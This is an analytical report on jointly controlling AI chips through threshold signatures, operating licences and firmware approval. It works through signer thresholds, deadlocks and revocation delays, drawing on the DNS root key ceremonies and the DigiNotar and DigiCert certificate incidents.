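Threshold signing builds on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Secret sharing relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the private key is 7, and any two of three signers should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x*. The key is the line's height at *x* = 0, and the signers' shares are its heights at 1, 2 and 3. The arithmetic wraps around at 17, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so the shares are 11, 15 and 2 (19 minus 17).

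Signers 1 and 2 can recover the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. The other pairs use different multipliers. Signer 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one line passes through that key and the share of 11. The dealer uses a parabola to require three signers, and a curve of degree *k* − 1 to require *k* signers. Real keys have up to about 76 digits, so nobody can guess them.

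The weakness of this scheme is that the dealer knows the whole key. Rival states would probably rather create the key jointly. Each signer secretly draws its own line and tells every other signer the line's height at the recipient's position. Suppose the three lines are 2 + 3*x*, 4 + 10*x* and 1 + 8*x*. At position 1 their heights are 5, 14 and 9, which add up to 28, or 11 after wrapping around. This is the same share signer 1 had before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 4*x*. But no one knows that the key is 7, because no one has added up the 2, the 4 and the 1.

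### Signing without assembling the key

If the signers had to pool their shares whenever they wanted to sign, whoever ran the computer that combined them could copy the key. A threshold signature avoids this. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, give a detailed specification of one such method, FROST. It comes from a research group linked to the internet's standards bodies and does not have the status of a standard. Signing takes two rounds:

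1. Each participating signer picks secret random numbers for one-time use and sends a coordinator their public counterparts.
2. The coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of these public numbers. Each signer checks the message and returns a partial signature.

The coordinator then adds up the partial signatures and tests the result against the group's public key.

The sum works because the shares combine by simple multiplication and addition. Let *c* be a fingerprint of the message and the public numbers, *rᵢ* signer *i*'s one-time number, *sᵢ* its share, and *λᵢ* the multiplier for that share, such as the 2 and −1 above. Leaving out a second one-time number that FROST adds to prevent a type of forgery, the partial signature is

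*zᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *c* × *λᵢ* × *sᵢ*.

Suppose signers 1 and 2 pick the one-time numbers 3 and 6, and the fingerprint is 5. Signer 1 returns 3 + 5 × 2 × 11 = 113, which wraps around to 11. Signer 2 returns 6 − 5 × 15 = −69, which wraps around to 16. Their sum is 27, which wraps around to 10. A single signer who knew the key was 7 and used the one-time number 9 would have computed 9 + 5 × 7 = 44, which also wraps around to 10.

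A chip therefore checks the combined signature with one public key, just as it would check a signature from a single signer. One version of FROST produces signatures compatible with Ed25519, a common signature scheme, so a chip that can already check Ed25519 needs no new circuits. This version would not suit every proposed chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025) describes a main design for operating licences that uses a different scheme, ECDSA, which needs its own threshold methods.

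The coordinator cannot forge a signature, but any participant can spoil a signing session by sending a faulty partial signature or failing to respond. Connolly and colleagues show how to trace a faulty partial signature to its sender, but leave it to the system's operators to detect who has failed to respond. Under a five-of-seven rule, the coordinator can replace that participant with one of the two signers in reserve and try again. Two such participants can delay a signature, but three can block it because only four willing signers remain.

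### Checking separate signatures instead

A chip or a verifier could also store all seven signers' public keys and accept any order with five valid signatures. Anyone with a copy of the order can then see who signed it. A threshold signature hides who signed, since any of 21 groups of five could have produced it. If five states wrongly revoked the credentials of China's chips, each could deny taking part. The signers could promise to record every order in a public log, but verifiers would have to reject any order not in the log, because conspirators would otherwise leave theirs out.

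Separate signatures are also easier to organise. The signers don't need to create a key together or be online at the same time, and each can use its own equipment and a different signature scheme. If mathematicians broke one scheme, the others would still be secure.

Threshold signing makes it easier to change the membership than giving each signer a separate key. In Petrie's main design, the factory builds the public key into the chip's circuits, so nobody can tamper with it or update it later. If those circuits held seven separate keys, a state that joined afterwards could never sign for existing chips. With a threshold key, the old signers can issue new shares to the new group while the public key stays the same. The old shares still work together, however, so the old group can keep signing until at least three of the seven original signers destroy theirs.

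Separate signatures seem better for a list of revoked certificates, because verifiers run ordinary software that they can update and because it matters who signed. The case for threshold signing is stronger for operating licences, which the chip itself has to check for years.

### How many signers can abuse the power or block it

If *k* of *n* signers must sign a revocation, any *k* who collude can revoke a sound chip's credentials. To see how many it takes to block a justified revocation, suppose *b* signers refuse. The other *n* − *b* can still sign as long as there are at least *k* of them, so the refusals succeed only when *n* − *b* < *k*. The smallest number that does this is

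*b* = *n* − *k* + 1.

Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block a change, but it needs *n* − *k* + 1. Under a five-of-seven rule, their formula gives two, but if two signers refuse, the other five can still sign.

The number of signers needed to abuse the power and the number needed to block its use add up to *n* + 1, which is eight when there are seven signers. Raising the threshold by one signature therefore means it takes one more signer to abuse the power and one fewer to block it. Making both harder requires adding signers. For example, if the members wanted each to take five signers, they would need a five-of-nine rule.

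Signers can also be unavailable for innocent reasons, such as a broken device or a public holiday. Suppose the body can reach each signer 90% of the time, and signers' absences are independent of one another. Under a five-of-seven rule, its chance of reaching enough signers is the sum of its chances of reaching exactly five, six and seven, which is 12.4% + 37.2% + 47.8% = 97.4%.

| Signatures needed, of 7 | Signers who can abuse the power | Refusals that block it | Chance of reaching enough signers |
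|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | Over 99.99% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 99.98% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 97.4% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 85.0% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 47.8% |

Requiring all seven signatures protects best against a wrongful revocation, but more than half the time the body would be unable to act even if everyone agreed.

### Why licences reverse the calculation

A chip that needs an operating licence stops working when the licence isn't renewed, so states can shut it down by refusing to sign. If five of seven states must sign each renewal, any three can stop every chip. A body that adopted a five-of-seven rule for revocations and then copied it to licences would therefore cut the number of states needed to shut down a rival's chips from five to three.

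For a shutdown to require five of the seven signers, the body would have to let any three issue a licence. If any one signer could issue a licence, all seven would have to refuse in order to withhold it. Aarne and Petrie discuss this choice of threshold for extending the life of a chip's current firmware. They note that if two of only three approvers must sign, two can collude to make demands of the third.

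Losing shares has the same effect as refusing to sign, except that it can be permanent. If three of seven signers lost their shares under a five-of-seven rule, nobody could ever issue another licence under that key, and chips with the key built into their circuits would be useless once their current licences ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several countries or regions. This makes loss less likely, but each backup could be stolen.

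A low threshold also makes it easier to sign contradictory orders. Any two groups of *k* signers out of *n* share at least 2*k* − *n* members, if that number is positive. Under a five-of-seven rule, any two groups share at least three signers, so at least three people would have to sign both orders. Under a three-of-seven rule, the groups may have no members in common, and one group could keep licensing chips that the other four signers had agreed to stop.

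Aarne and Petrie describe how a single state could evade rules it had agreed to. All the approvers agree to stricter firmware, but one of them secretly signs an extension of the old firmware for its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver cannot issue two conflicting orders. They leave the details to further research.

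### Unanimity, supermajorities and unequal shares

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, new rules need every approver's signature, but a majority can extend the firmware already in use. Requiring unanimity for new rules makes sense because it stops one group of states from writing rules that suit its own politics, and if the approvers fail to agree, the old rules can usually continue for a while.

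Revoking a stolen signing key is different, because blocking revocation keeps the key valid, which is what the state using it wants. Requiring only a supermajority would remove that state's veto, but major states would probably insist on keeping one.

Unequal numbers of shares could give some members a veto without giving one to every member, but a member's power may not match its number of shares. Suppose the United States and China each hold three of seven shares, and India holds one. If five shares are needed to sign, the United States and China each have a veto. India's share makes no difference, because the other two can sign without India and neither can sign with only India. If the threshold falls to four, any two of the three countries can sign, and India has as much power as either of the others. A small state that is offered a share should therefore ask which combinations of members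 can sign without it.

### Signers who are not independent

The 97.4% figure assumed that the signers' absences were unrelated. Now suppose three of the seven are close allies who share a communications network and take part either together or not at all. Each is still reachable 90% of the time. Under a five-of-seven rule, the other four can't sign without them, so the body can act only when the allies are available and at least two of the other four are too:

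0.9 × 0.9963 ≈ 89.7%.

The alliance raises the chance of being unable to act from 2.6% to 10.3%, although no signer has become less reliable. But it makes unanimity more practical, raising the chance of reaching all seven signers from 47.8% to 59.0%, because fewer things can fail independently.

The effect on abuse is larger. Suppose each signer has a 10% chance of approving a particular wrongful revocation. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five approve it is about 1 in 5,700. If the three allies always decide together, it is about 1 in 190. The allies need only two more signers to revoke a rival's credentials, and they can block any revocation by themselves. If five of seven must sign licences, the three allies can also shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

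Even these figures are too reassuring, because states don't refuse at random. A signer who answers routine requests 99% of the time may refuse every request that concerns an ally. A body could handle ordinary key thefts well and still be unable to act in the case its members created it for. When choosing *k*, the members should count blocs that are likely to act together rather than individual signers. Aarne and Petrie expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc, so splitting one country's vote among several representatives would not help much.

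### How the internet guards its root key

The best-known key jointly controlled by people from many countries is the root key-signing key (KSK) of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into internet addresses. The key begins a chain of signatures that lets computers detect forged addresses. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, operates the key under contract to its parent organization. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the rules. IANA is the name for ICANN's work of coordinating domain names and addresses.

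| Role | People | What each person keeps | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | 7 for each of two sites | The key to a safe deposit box at the site, which contains a smart card | 3 of 7, to activate the device that holds the root key |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 | A smart card with a share of the key that protects the backup | 5 of 7, to restore the backup |

These 21 people are unpaid volunteers, though they can claim travel costs and a stipend, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. They cannot be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root's records. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists two recovery share holders in the United States and one each in China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago. Recovery requires five of the seven shares, so three holders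 would have to refuse in order to block it, and no country could do that through its own residents alone.

PTI usually holds four ceremonies a year, and at each one it uses the root key to sign the working keys for a three-month period. The officers help to activate the device, watch the procedure and attest that PTI followed it. IANA (2026) announced that auditors had found no exceptions in the root key's management for the sixteenth audit in a row.

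The device holds the entire key, so this arrangement is not threshold signing. The smart cards also stay in PTI's building, and they all have the same published PIN. The officers' power therefore depends more on locks, cameras and witnesses than on cryptography. If the officers cannot attend and a signature is about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows PTI to drill open the safe deposit boxes on camera. If both sites are inaccessible, PTI can create a temporary root key elsewhere and publish it.

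These overrides are sensible for the domain name system, where an expired signature could stop people around the world from reaching websites, but rival states would struggle to accept them for revocations. Both sites are in the United States, one on each coast, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010). A US agency that seized either site would have the device and the cards in the same building, even if the foreign officers objected. If seven states each kept a FROST share at home, seizing one building would yield only one share.

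Signers from different countries can become unavailable at the same time, as happened during the pandemic. IANA looks for volunteers from as many regions and cultures as possible, but travel restrictions in 2020 affected nearly all of them at once. According to ICANN, officers could attend ceremonies only remotely for a time. A timeline from NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group, shows that the restrictions also delayed preparations for a new root key, and that normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. In April 2020, PTI added a section to its disaster procedure on signing further ahead than usual. That works for routine records whose content PTI can prepare in advance, but a revocation can't be signed before anyone knows which credential to revoke.

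PTI finally generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Many of the computers that check signatures automatically accept a new root key after observing it for 30 days, and more than 95% of those that reported their status had accepted this one by July 2026. The system switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, the second such change since signing began in 2010. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relayed ICANN's announcement that the change had gone as planned, though ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules its deletion for April.

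The root key's sixteen-year record is good evidence that volunteers from many countries can reliably form a quorum. But almost everyone wants the ceremonies to succeed, and the officers have only had to confirm that PTI followed a script, never to decide whether a rival country's laboratory has stolen a key.

### What the signatures cannot settle

Five valid signatures prove that someone used five shares, not that the evidence for revocation was true. If all seven signers rely on the same false report from Nvidia about a stolen key, requiring more signatures does not help. A high threshold protects against mistakes only if the signers have different sources, such as their own laboratories or intelligence services. Signers also have to check what they are signing. An order to revoke 10,000 certificates is a long list of serial numbers, and a dishonest coordinator could add a few hundred that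 nobody had discussed.

Cryptography also cannot show whether a signer acted freely. A government can order its own signer to sign or refuse, and can threaten or bribe someone else's. A threshold signature hides the signers' identities from outsiders but not from the coordinator, so a signer under pressure cannot count on refusing in secret. With a higher *k*, a government has to pressure more signers to force a wrongful revocation, but fewer to block a justified one.

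Nvidia could also act without the five required signers if it were able to install firmware that replaced the body's public key or skipped the signature check, and the US government might order it to do so. To prevent this, the members would need to require their own signatures on firmware too, as Aarne and Petrie's design does, or take the check out of firmware altogether.

Petrie takes the second approach. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, would each check licences separately and control an essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100. The public key would be built into the blocks' circuits, so no firmware update could change it. But the vendor would still design those circuits, and Petrie lists a backdoor added during design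 or manufacture as a remaining threat. The proposed defence is to audit the design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips.

Attestation has a simpler version of the same problem. Even if the body needed five signatures to revoke a certificate, Nvidia could mark that certificate as revoked in its own records, and any verifier that consulted them would reject the chip. The parties would have to agree that their verifiers would treat Nvidia's entry as a reason to investigate and would reject the chip only once the body had signed.

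## What happens to the chips if the signers cannot agree?

If the signers cannot agree to renew an operating licence, the chips that depend on it stop, even though nobody has voted to stop them. Chips that rely only on attestation keep computing, because a disagreement leaves their certificates valid. To limit the effects of a deadlock over licences, designers have proposed that a smaller group of signers could extend the old licence, or that chips with expired licences could keep a guaranteed minimum of computing. Both proposals would make the rules easier to evade.

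### Why the chips stop by default

Expiring licences work even if the owner would block an order to stop, because the owner has to make contact to keep the chip running. They also work on a chip that the signers cannot find, which Petrie gives as a reason for using them.

Many chips would be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million more to China and nearly 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Withholding licences would not stop those chips, because they were not built to require a licence.

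Inspectors could stop any chip in a monitored data centre by cutting its power, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort. Cutting power requires no special hardware, but the host state controls the building and could expel the inspectors and reconnect the supply. Of the eight proposed agreements they compare, four include kill switches and three include licences that can reach a chip without an internet connection.

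### How Petrie's off-switch works

The most detailed design for stopping chips this way is the one Petrie published in September 2025. Each of its thousands of security blocks works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number of 128 binary digits, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever issues the licences.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
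3. The block checks the signature against the public key in its circuits and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it permits. At zero, it halts the piece of logic it controls, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. Petrie estimates that even after five years of licensing a million chips, a new number would have about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching any earlier one.

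The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If the power failed during a deadlock, a chip with three days of permission left would lose all of it, and the owner could not restart the chip until the signers agreed again.

Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the chip. Having that many makes the chip hard to unlock, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. But Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop a chip from working even though its owner has done nothing wrong.

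Petrie's estimate assumes two licences per block per day. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, that is 20 billion signatures a day, or more than 230,000 a second. Unless a later version let one signature cover many blocks, each signer would need a machine that approved requests automatically until someone stopped it. A government could then withhold its signature from every chip with one instruction, and claim that the machine had broken down.

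Petrie also considers accidents. Encrypted backups would protect against losing the signing key. If communications failed, licences that lasted several days would leave time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a storage device. Renewal is harder for data centres that are deliberately cut off from the internet, because about 10 kilobytes of random numbers must leave the building each time, and a military laboratory might fear that someone would hide stolen data in those numbers. Backups and satellite links do not help if a signer has its key and a working connection but chooses not to sign.

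*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within a year if they had certain common security features, though attackers with expensive equipment might still defeat it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes built-in off-switches as still needing research and development, and joint control by several parties as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype of joint control, and one of the open questions is what should happen when a signer does not respond.

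### A deadlock over new firmware

Aarne and Petrie give a partial answer in their scheme for updating firmware, in which every approver must sign a new version but a majority can extend the current one. Each version expires after, for example, three months, so that owners can't avoid stricter rules by continuing to run an old one.

Suppose there are five approvers and version 7 expires on 31 March. Four want version 8 to lower the limit on training runs, and the fifth refuses to sign. If extensions were impossible, every chip would lock on 1 April, including those in the four states that supported the change. If any three approvers could extend version 7 to the end of June, the chips could keep running under the old limit while talks continued.

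A shorter firmware lifetime brings new rules into use faster but leaves less time to settle a dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest perhaps one month for the earliest versions, so that users install bug fixes quickly, and longer once the firmware is stable. They also warn that a state could delay installing stricter firmware until the others had done so. In 90 days, 100,000 chips each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the limit in the earlier examples. In 30 days, they could just reach the limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes another way to force updates, in which each operating licence specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with. An owner could then delay an update only until the current licence expired.

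Expiring firmware could also trap a state that wants to leave the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that governments will want a plausible way out in case their view of AI changes, and recommends four months' notice. Finke assumes that signatories have no hardware controls over each other's chips. If firmware expired after three months, a departing state's chips could lock before its notice period ended, unless the remaining signatories agreed to extend the firmware.

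### When one state has freed its own chips

The most dangerous deadlock is one a state creates on purpose. Suppose state B discovers how to run its chips without valid firmware and then refuses to sign anything. If the agreement has no provision for extensions, the other states' chips lock when the current version expires. Even if B can run only 100,000 of its million chips this way, and so loses 90% of its computing power, it still has the only large stock of modern chips that works.

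B could demand concessions in exchange for each renewal, and the others might badly misjudge the threat. They would expect B to give way before the deadline because its own chips were about to lock too, and only B would know that enough of its chips would keep running.

Freeing chips by physical tampering would probably be slow, since someone would have to open them one at a time. Aarne and Petrie worry more about a software or firmware flaw that could free many at once. Checking licences in fixed circuits, as in Petrie's off-switch, would reduce that risk. But B could get the same advantage without breaking any protection, by hiding a stock of older chips that never needed permission.

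If a majority can extend the firmware, B can no longer shut the others down, but it can still veto the update that would repair the flaw. The others remain bound by rules that B has escaped, and cannot relax those rules without B's signature. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make many key states reject an agreement whose rules the chips enforce.

A repair could require fewer signatures than a new rule. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest requiring a smaller majority to change a setting within a fixed range than to replace the whole system. Although a chip can check whether a number is within its range, it cannot check whether new code only repairs a flaw, so the smaller majority could add a new restriction by labeling it a repair.

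### Secret extensions of old rules

If any single approver could extend the firmware's validity, no state could disable the others' chips by withholding its approval. But a state could then publicly sign stricter firmware while secretly extending the old version for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies, which states could combine.

The simplest remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, so that B needs other approvers to agree. This works with existing technology, but it also makes extensions easier to block. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, because a group of states could withhold an extension until the leading AI powers shared more of the benefits or accepted stricter safety rules. The remedy is most useful when there are many approvers who do not act as a bloc. If there are only three, B needs only one ally to extend the old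 rules.

Attestation could reveal which firmware each chip is running, and rollback protection would stop B from reinstalling the old version after a check. Both measures should work well in declared data centres, as long as nobody has extracted the chips' keys. But B could claim to have lost some chips in transit, then run the old firmware on them at a secret site.

The most ambitious remedy is the secure processor mentioned earlier, which would not sign conflicting orders. Computer scientists call making conflicting statements equivocation, and *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) distinguishes between detecting it and preventing it. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) describes an existing way to prevent it, a trusted counter called TrInc that guarantees no two messages carry the same number.

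Numbering alone would expose a secret extension only afterwards. If B signed version 8 as order 41 and a secret extension of version 7 as order 42, its next public signature would be number 43, and the others would notice the gap. By then B might have operated under the old rules for three months. To prevent the extension, the processor would have to store each version's expiry date and reject any order that kept version 7 in force alongside version 8.

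Backups make it harder to prove that B has not signed an order. A second device holding a copy of B's key could sign one without leaving a record on the first. Petrie and Aarne say that proving a state had *not* signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. Backups protect everyone from a lost key, but they also give B more places to sign in secret unless the other states can inspect them all.

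Another option is to require signatures from outside witnesses. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a public log in which many independent parties check and sign each new entry. With more than 3,000 witnesses, even 1,000 acting together could not show different versions of the log to different people. Chips could likewise accept an extension only if enough witnesses had signed it, so B could not keep it secret. The witnesses would sign to confirm that they had seen the extension, not to approve it, but they could still block it by refusing to sign.

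### A guaranteed minimum of computing

A deadlock would do less harm if expired chips kept some capacity that no signer could take away. Aarne and Petrie compare this minimum to a bill of rights. The minimum could allow any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or workloads that the authorities had approved in advance, such as running a finished model with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips used to run finished models could always operate within this minimum. Only developers would then need licences, and a deadlock would halt research while existing services continued.

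The crudest version would slow every expired chip by the same amount, which could leave a large state with too much computing power and a hospital with too little to be of much use. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a US research institute, in which chips without a valid licence fall to 1% of their normal performance. At that rate, 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but two million would need less than five months. A hospital whose model normally analysed a scan in ten seconds would have to wait almost 17 minutes.

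Allowing only small clusters would avoid part of this problem, but the chips would have to verify that nobody had connected many small clusters into a large one. They could limit how much data leaves each cluster. But developers are getting better at training over slow connections, so a limit that is strict enough this year might be too loose in a few years. Ansari reports that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet links.

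Petrie and colleagues warn that approving particular models in advance is risky because people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release, when the approval can no longer be withdrawn. A state that could approve workloads by itself might also use that power to get around the international rules.

The hardest problem is that nobody can force an owner to update the guaranteed minimum, because anyone who could would also be able to reduce it to nothing. The designers would therefore have to get it right the first time, since an owner who benefited from a bug could refuse the fix forever. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very challenging in early versions of the technology, though perhaps possible later. Adding a guaranteed minimum later would presumably need every approver's signature, including those of states that liked being able to threaten a complete shutdown.

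### The case for letting any state stop everyone

Some might prefer to let a deadlock stop AI development. Aarne and Petrie set out the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so its development should continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders. States that fail to agree on a new limit can carry on as before under most treaties, but under this arrangement they would have to stop. Anyone who wanted to continue would then have to persuade the most worried government.

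Belfield describes joint control of chips as "akin to distributing a veto". Finke regards an agreement as more favourable than an ordinary treaty if any signatory can halt AI development by withholding its key. In Finke's view, great powers would comply with an ordinary treaty mainly to protect their reputations.

If any approver can veto a renewal, the chips could stop often. Suppose five approvers must all sign, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing each time. With four renewals a year, the chance of at least one refusal in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With monthly renewals, it is about 70%.

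Many of those refusals might be unrelated to safety. A state with a small AI industry would lose little from a shutdown and could demand trade concessions or territory for its signature. Ansari expects many states to find this leverage unacceptable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends safeguards such as judicial review for domestic controls on computing, but a court in one country could not make another country's government sign.

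A shutdown could also cut off hospitals and other essential services. Nvidia, which opposes kill switches, says its GPUs are used in CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar. The company has an interest in the outcome, and many of those devices would probably be exempt because CNAS and others would apply licensing mainly to specialised data-centre chips. A hospital's scanner would then keep working during a deadlock. But if the hospital sent its scans to a model in a data centre, the shutdown that stopped the laboratories could also cut off that service.

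Aarne and Petrie think a universal veto would be most feasible if it applied only to chips used for research and development, while the guaranteed minimum kept other services running. Because the same chips can be used for both, this depends on the mechanism that they consider too difficult for early versions. Without it, a government that vetoed a dangerous training run might also shut down medical services in its own country. That risk would make responsible governments hesitate to use the veto and make a reckless government's threat to use it more frightening.

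## How quickly must a real compromise be answered?

The more chips a compromise affects, the less time the parties have to answer it. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10,000 compromised chips need more than nine months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but 100,000 need only 29 days. Web certificate authorities, which normally have to revoke a website's certificate within 24 hours of learning that its key has leaked, have repeatedly missed such deadlines even though no rival could veto their decisions. Under a chip agreement, the state that benefits from the compromise might be able to block revocation indefinitely.

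### Detection, decision and spread

A response has three stages. Someone has to detect the compromise, whoever can revoke has to decide to do it, and the decision has to spread to the verifiers or chips that act on it. Until then, the owner gains computing time that the agreement should have prevented. One chip running for one day is a chip-day, so the owner's gain is

chip-days = chips × (days to detect + days to decide + days to spread).

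Suppose a laboratory has extracted the keys of 10,000 chips and the other states need ten days to notice. The signers might decide to revoke the chips' credentials within a day, or they might negotiate for 30. If the agreement relies on attestation and verifiers can reuse a status answer for 24 hours, as in the sample from Nvidia's status service, the revocation reaches verifiers within another day. If it relies on 90-day operating licences, a chip that renewed just before the decision keeps running for 90 more days.

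| Days to decide | Days to spread | Total, including 10 days to detect | Chip-days | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (status answer) | 12 | 120,000 | Detection, 83% of the total |
| 30 | 1 (status answer) | 41 | 410,000 | Decision, 73% |
| 1 | 90 (licence) | 101 | 1,010,000 | Spread, 89% |
| 30 | 90 (licence) | 130 | 1,300,000 | Spread, 69% |

Deciding in one day instead of 30 saves 290,000 chip-days in either system, which is 71% of the total with status answers but only 22% with licences. A body that uses long licences therefore gains relatively little from deciding quickly. Shorter licences would help more, but a deadlock would then stop everyone's chips sooner.

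The licence figures are upper limits. If renewal dates are spread evenly, the average chip has 45 days left, and the totals fall to 560,000 and 850,000 chip-days. Waiting for licences to expire is still the longest delay. The signers could refuse renewals while they negotiate. The two delays would then overlap, and the last chip would stop after 100 days instead of 130.

The chip-days also measure different things in the two systems. With attestation, they measure computing that passes as compliant, and the chips keep running after revocation. With licences, they measure computing that the other states cannot yet stop, even if they know about it.

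A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so even the slowest response in the table would stop the laboratory before it was halfway through. With 100,000 compromised chips, a 12-day response would stop the run about 40% of the way through, but a 41-day response would come 12 days after the run had finished.

Ten days to detect the theft is probably optimistic, since a copied key is hard to notice. If detection took a year, the speed of the other two stages would hardly matter.

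### Forty-one days at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. An intruder broke into its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation by the security company Fox-IT, reports that DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after it repaired an automatic check that had stopped working. That day it revoked the forged certificates it knew of, and it revoked more over the following week. By the end of July its staff thought they had contained the breach.

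They had missed a certificate for Google's websites. From 4 August, attackers used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably gaining access to their email. DigiNotar had kept the break-in secret, even after learning on 28 July that someone in Iran had checked the status of another forged certificate. The break-in became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning from the Chrome browser, which makes an extra check on Google's certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after discovering the breach.

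By then, Hoogstraaten and colleagues found, computers at 298,140 internet addresses had queried DigiNotar about the certificate's validity, and 95% of the requests came from Iran. DigiNotar's status service returned "good" 654,313 times, because the normal practice was to approve any certificate that nobody had revoked, even one missing from the company's records. DigiNotar could have detected the attack from its own logs. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that certificate authorities and browser makers agree on, now forbid most authorities from returning "good" for a certificate they never issued. A status service for chips could follow the same rule and treat a surge of queries about an unknown chip as an alarm.

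The intruder had also tampered with the logs, so nobody could be sure they had found every forged certificate. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, but DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September. Public services such as vehicle registration depended on certificates of this kind. This stage took 25 days even though the compromise was public and the government supported revocation.

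A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, little more than three weeks after the public learned of the breach. The prospect of bankruptcy gives a vendor another reason to hide a stolen key, and hiding it lengthens the detection stage for everyone else. A secret break-in at a GPU provisioning facility could follow the same course, but the victims would be governments relying on false reports.

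### The court order against DigiCert

In 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert found its own mistake and disclosed it promptly, but still missed the deadline for revoking the affected certificates. It had left out an underscore when checking that some customers controlled their internet domains. Nobody had stolen a key, but the rules required revocation within 24 hours, and DigiCert wrote in its first incident report that it did not expect a delay. It began notifying customers on 29 July. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* reported that the problem affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers.

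One of those customers, Alegeus, provides portals for employee healthcare benefits. It sued DigiCert in Utah the next day, and within hours the court granted a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a judge can issue before hearing the other side. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) reports Alegeus's successful arguments that millions of people could lose access to their healthcare accounts, that DigiCert had caused the problem, and that a seven-day delay would not harm DigiCert. This comparison of harms leaves out the people who rely on the certificates to know that a website is genuine. Alegeus also called the deadline "self-imposed", although it came from the industry's rules. The court did not have all the contract documents.

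DigiCert then gave all its customers until 3 August, although only Alegeus had a court order. A contributor to the online discussion *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* argued that DigiCert should have revoked everyone else's certificates on time. DigiCert's own account, Rowley's *DigiCert* (2024), attributes the delay mostly to the difficulty of replacing so many certificates in a day. Some customers never saw the notice, others took it for a scam, and most had no automatic way to install a replacement. DigiCert tried to work out which customers had exceptional reasons for delay, but reviewing their requests overwhelmed its staff.

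About 117 hours passed between the notice and the final revocations. DigiCert (2024) expected the change to reach its status services within another four hours, so spreading it accounted for at most about 3% of the delay. The fault was procedural and there is no sign that the delay hurt anyone, so the case is better evidence of the pressure on whoever has to revoke than of the danger of waiting.

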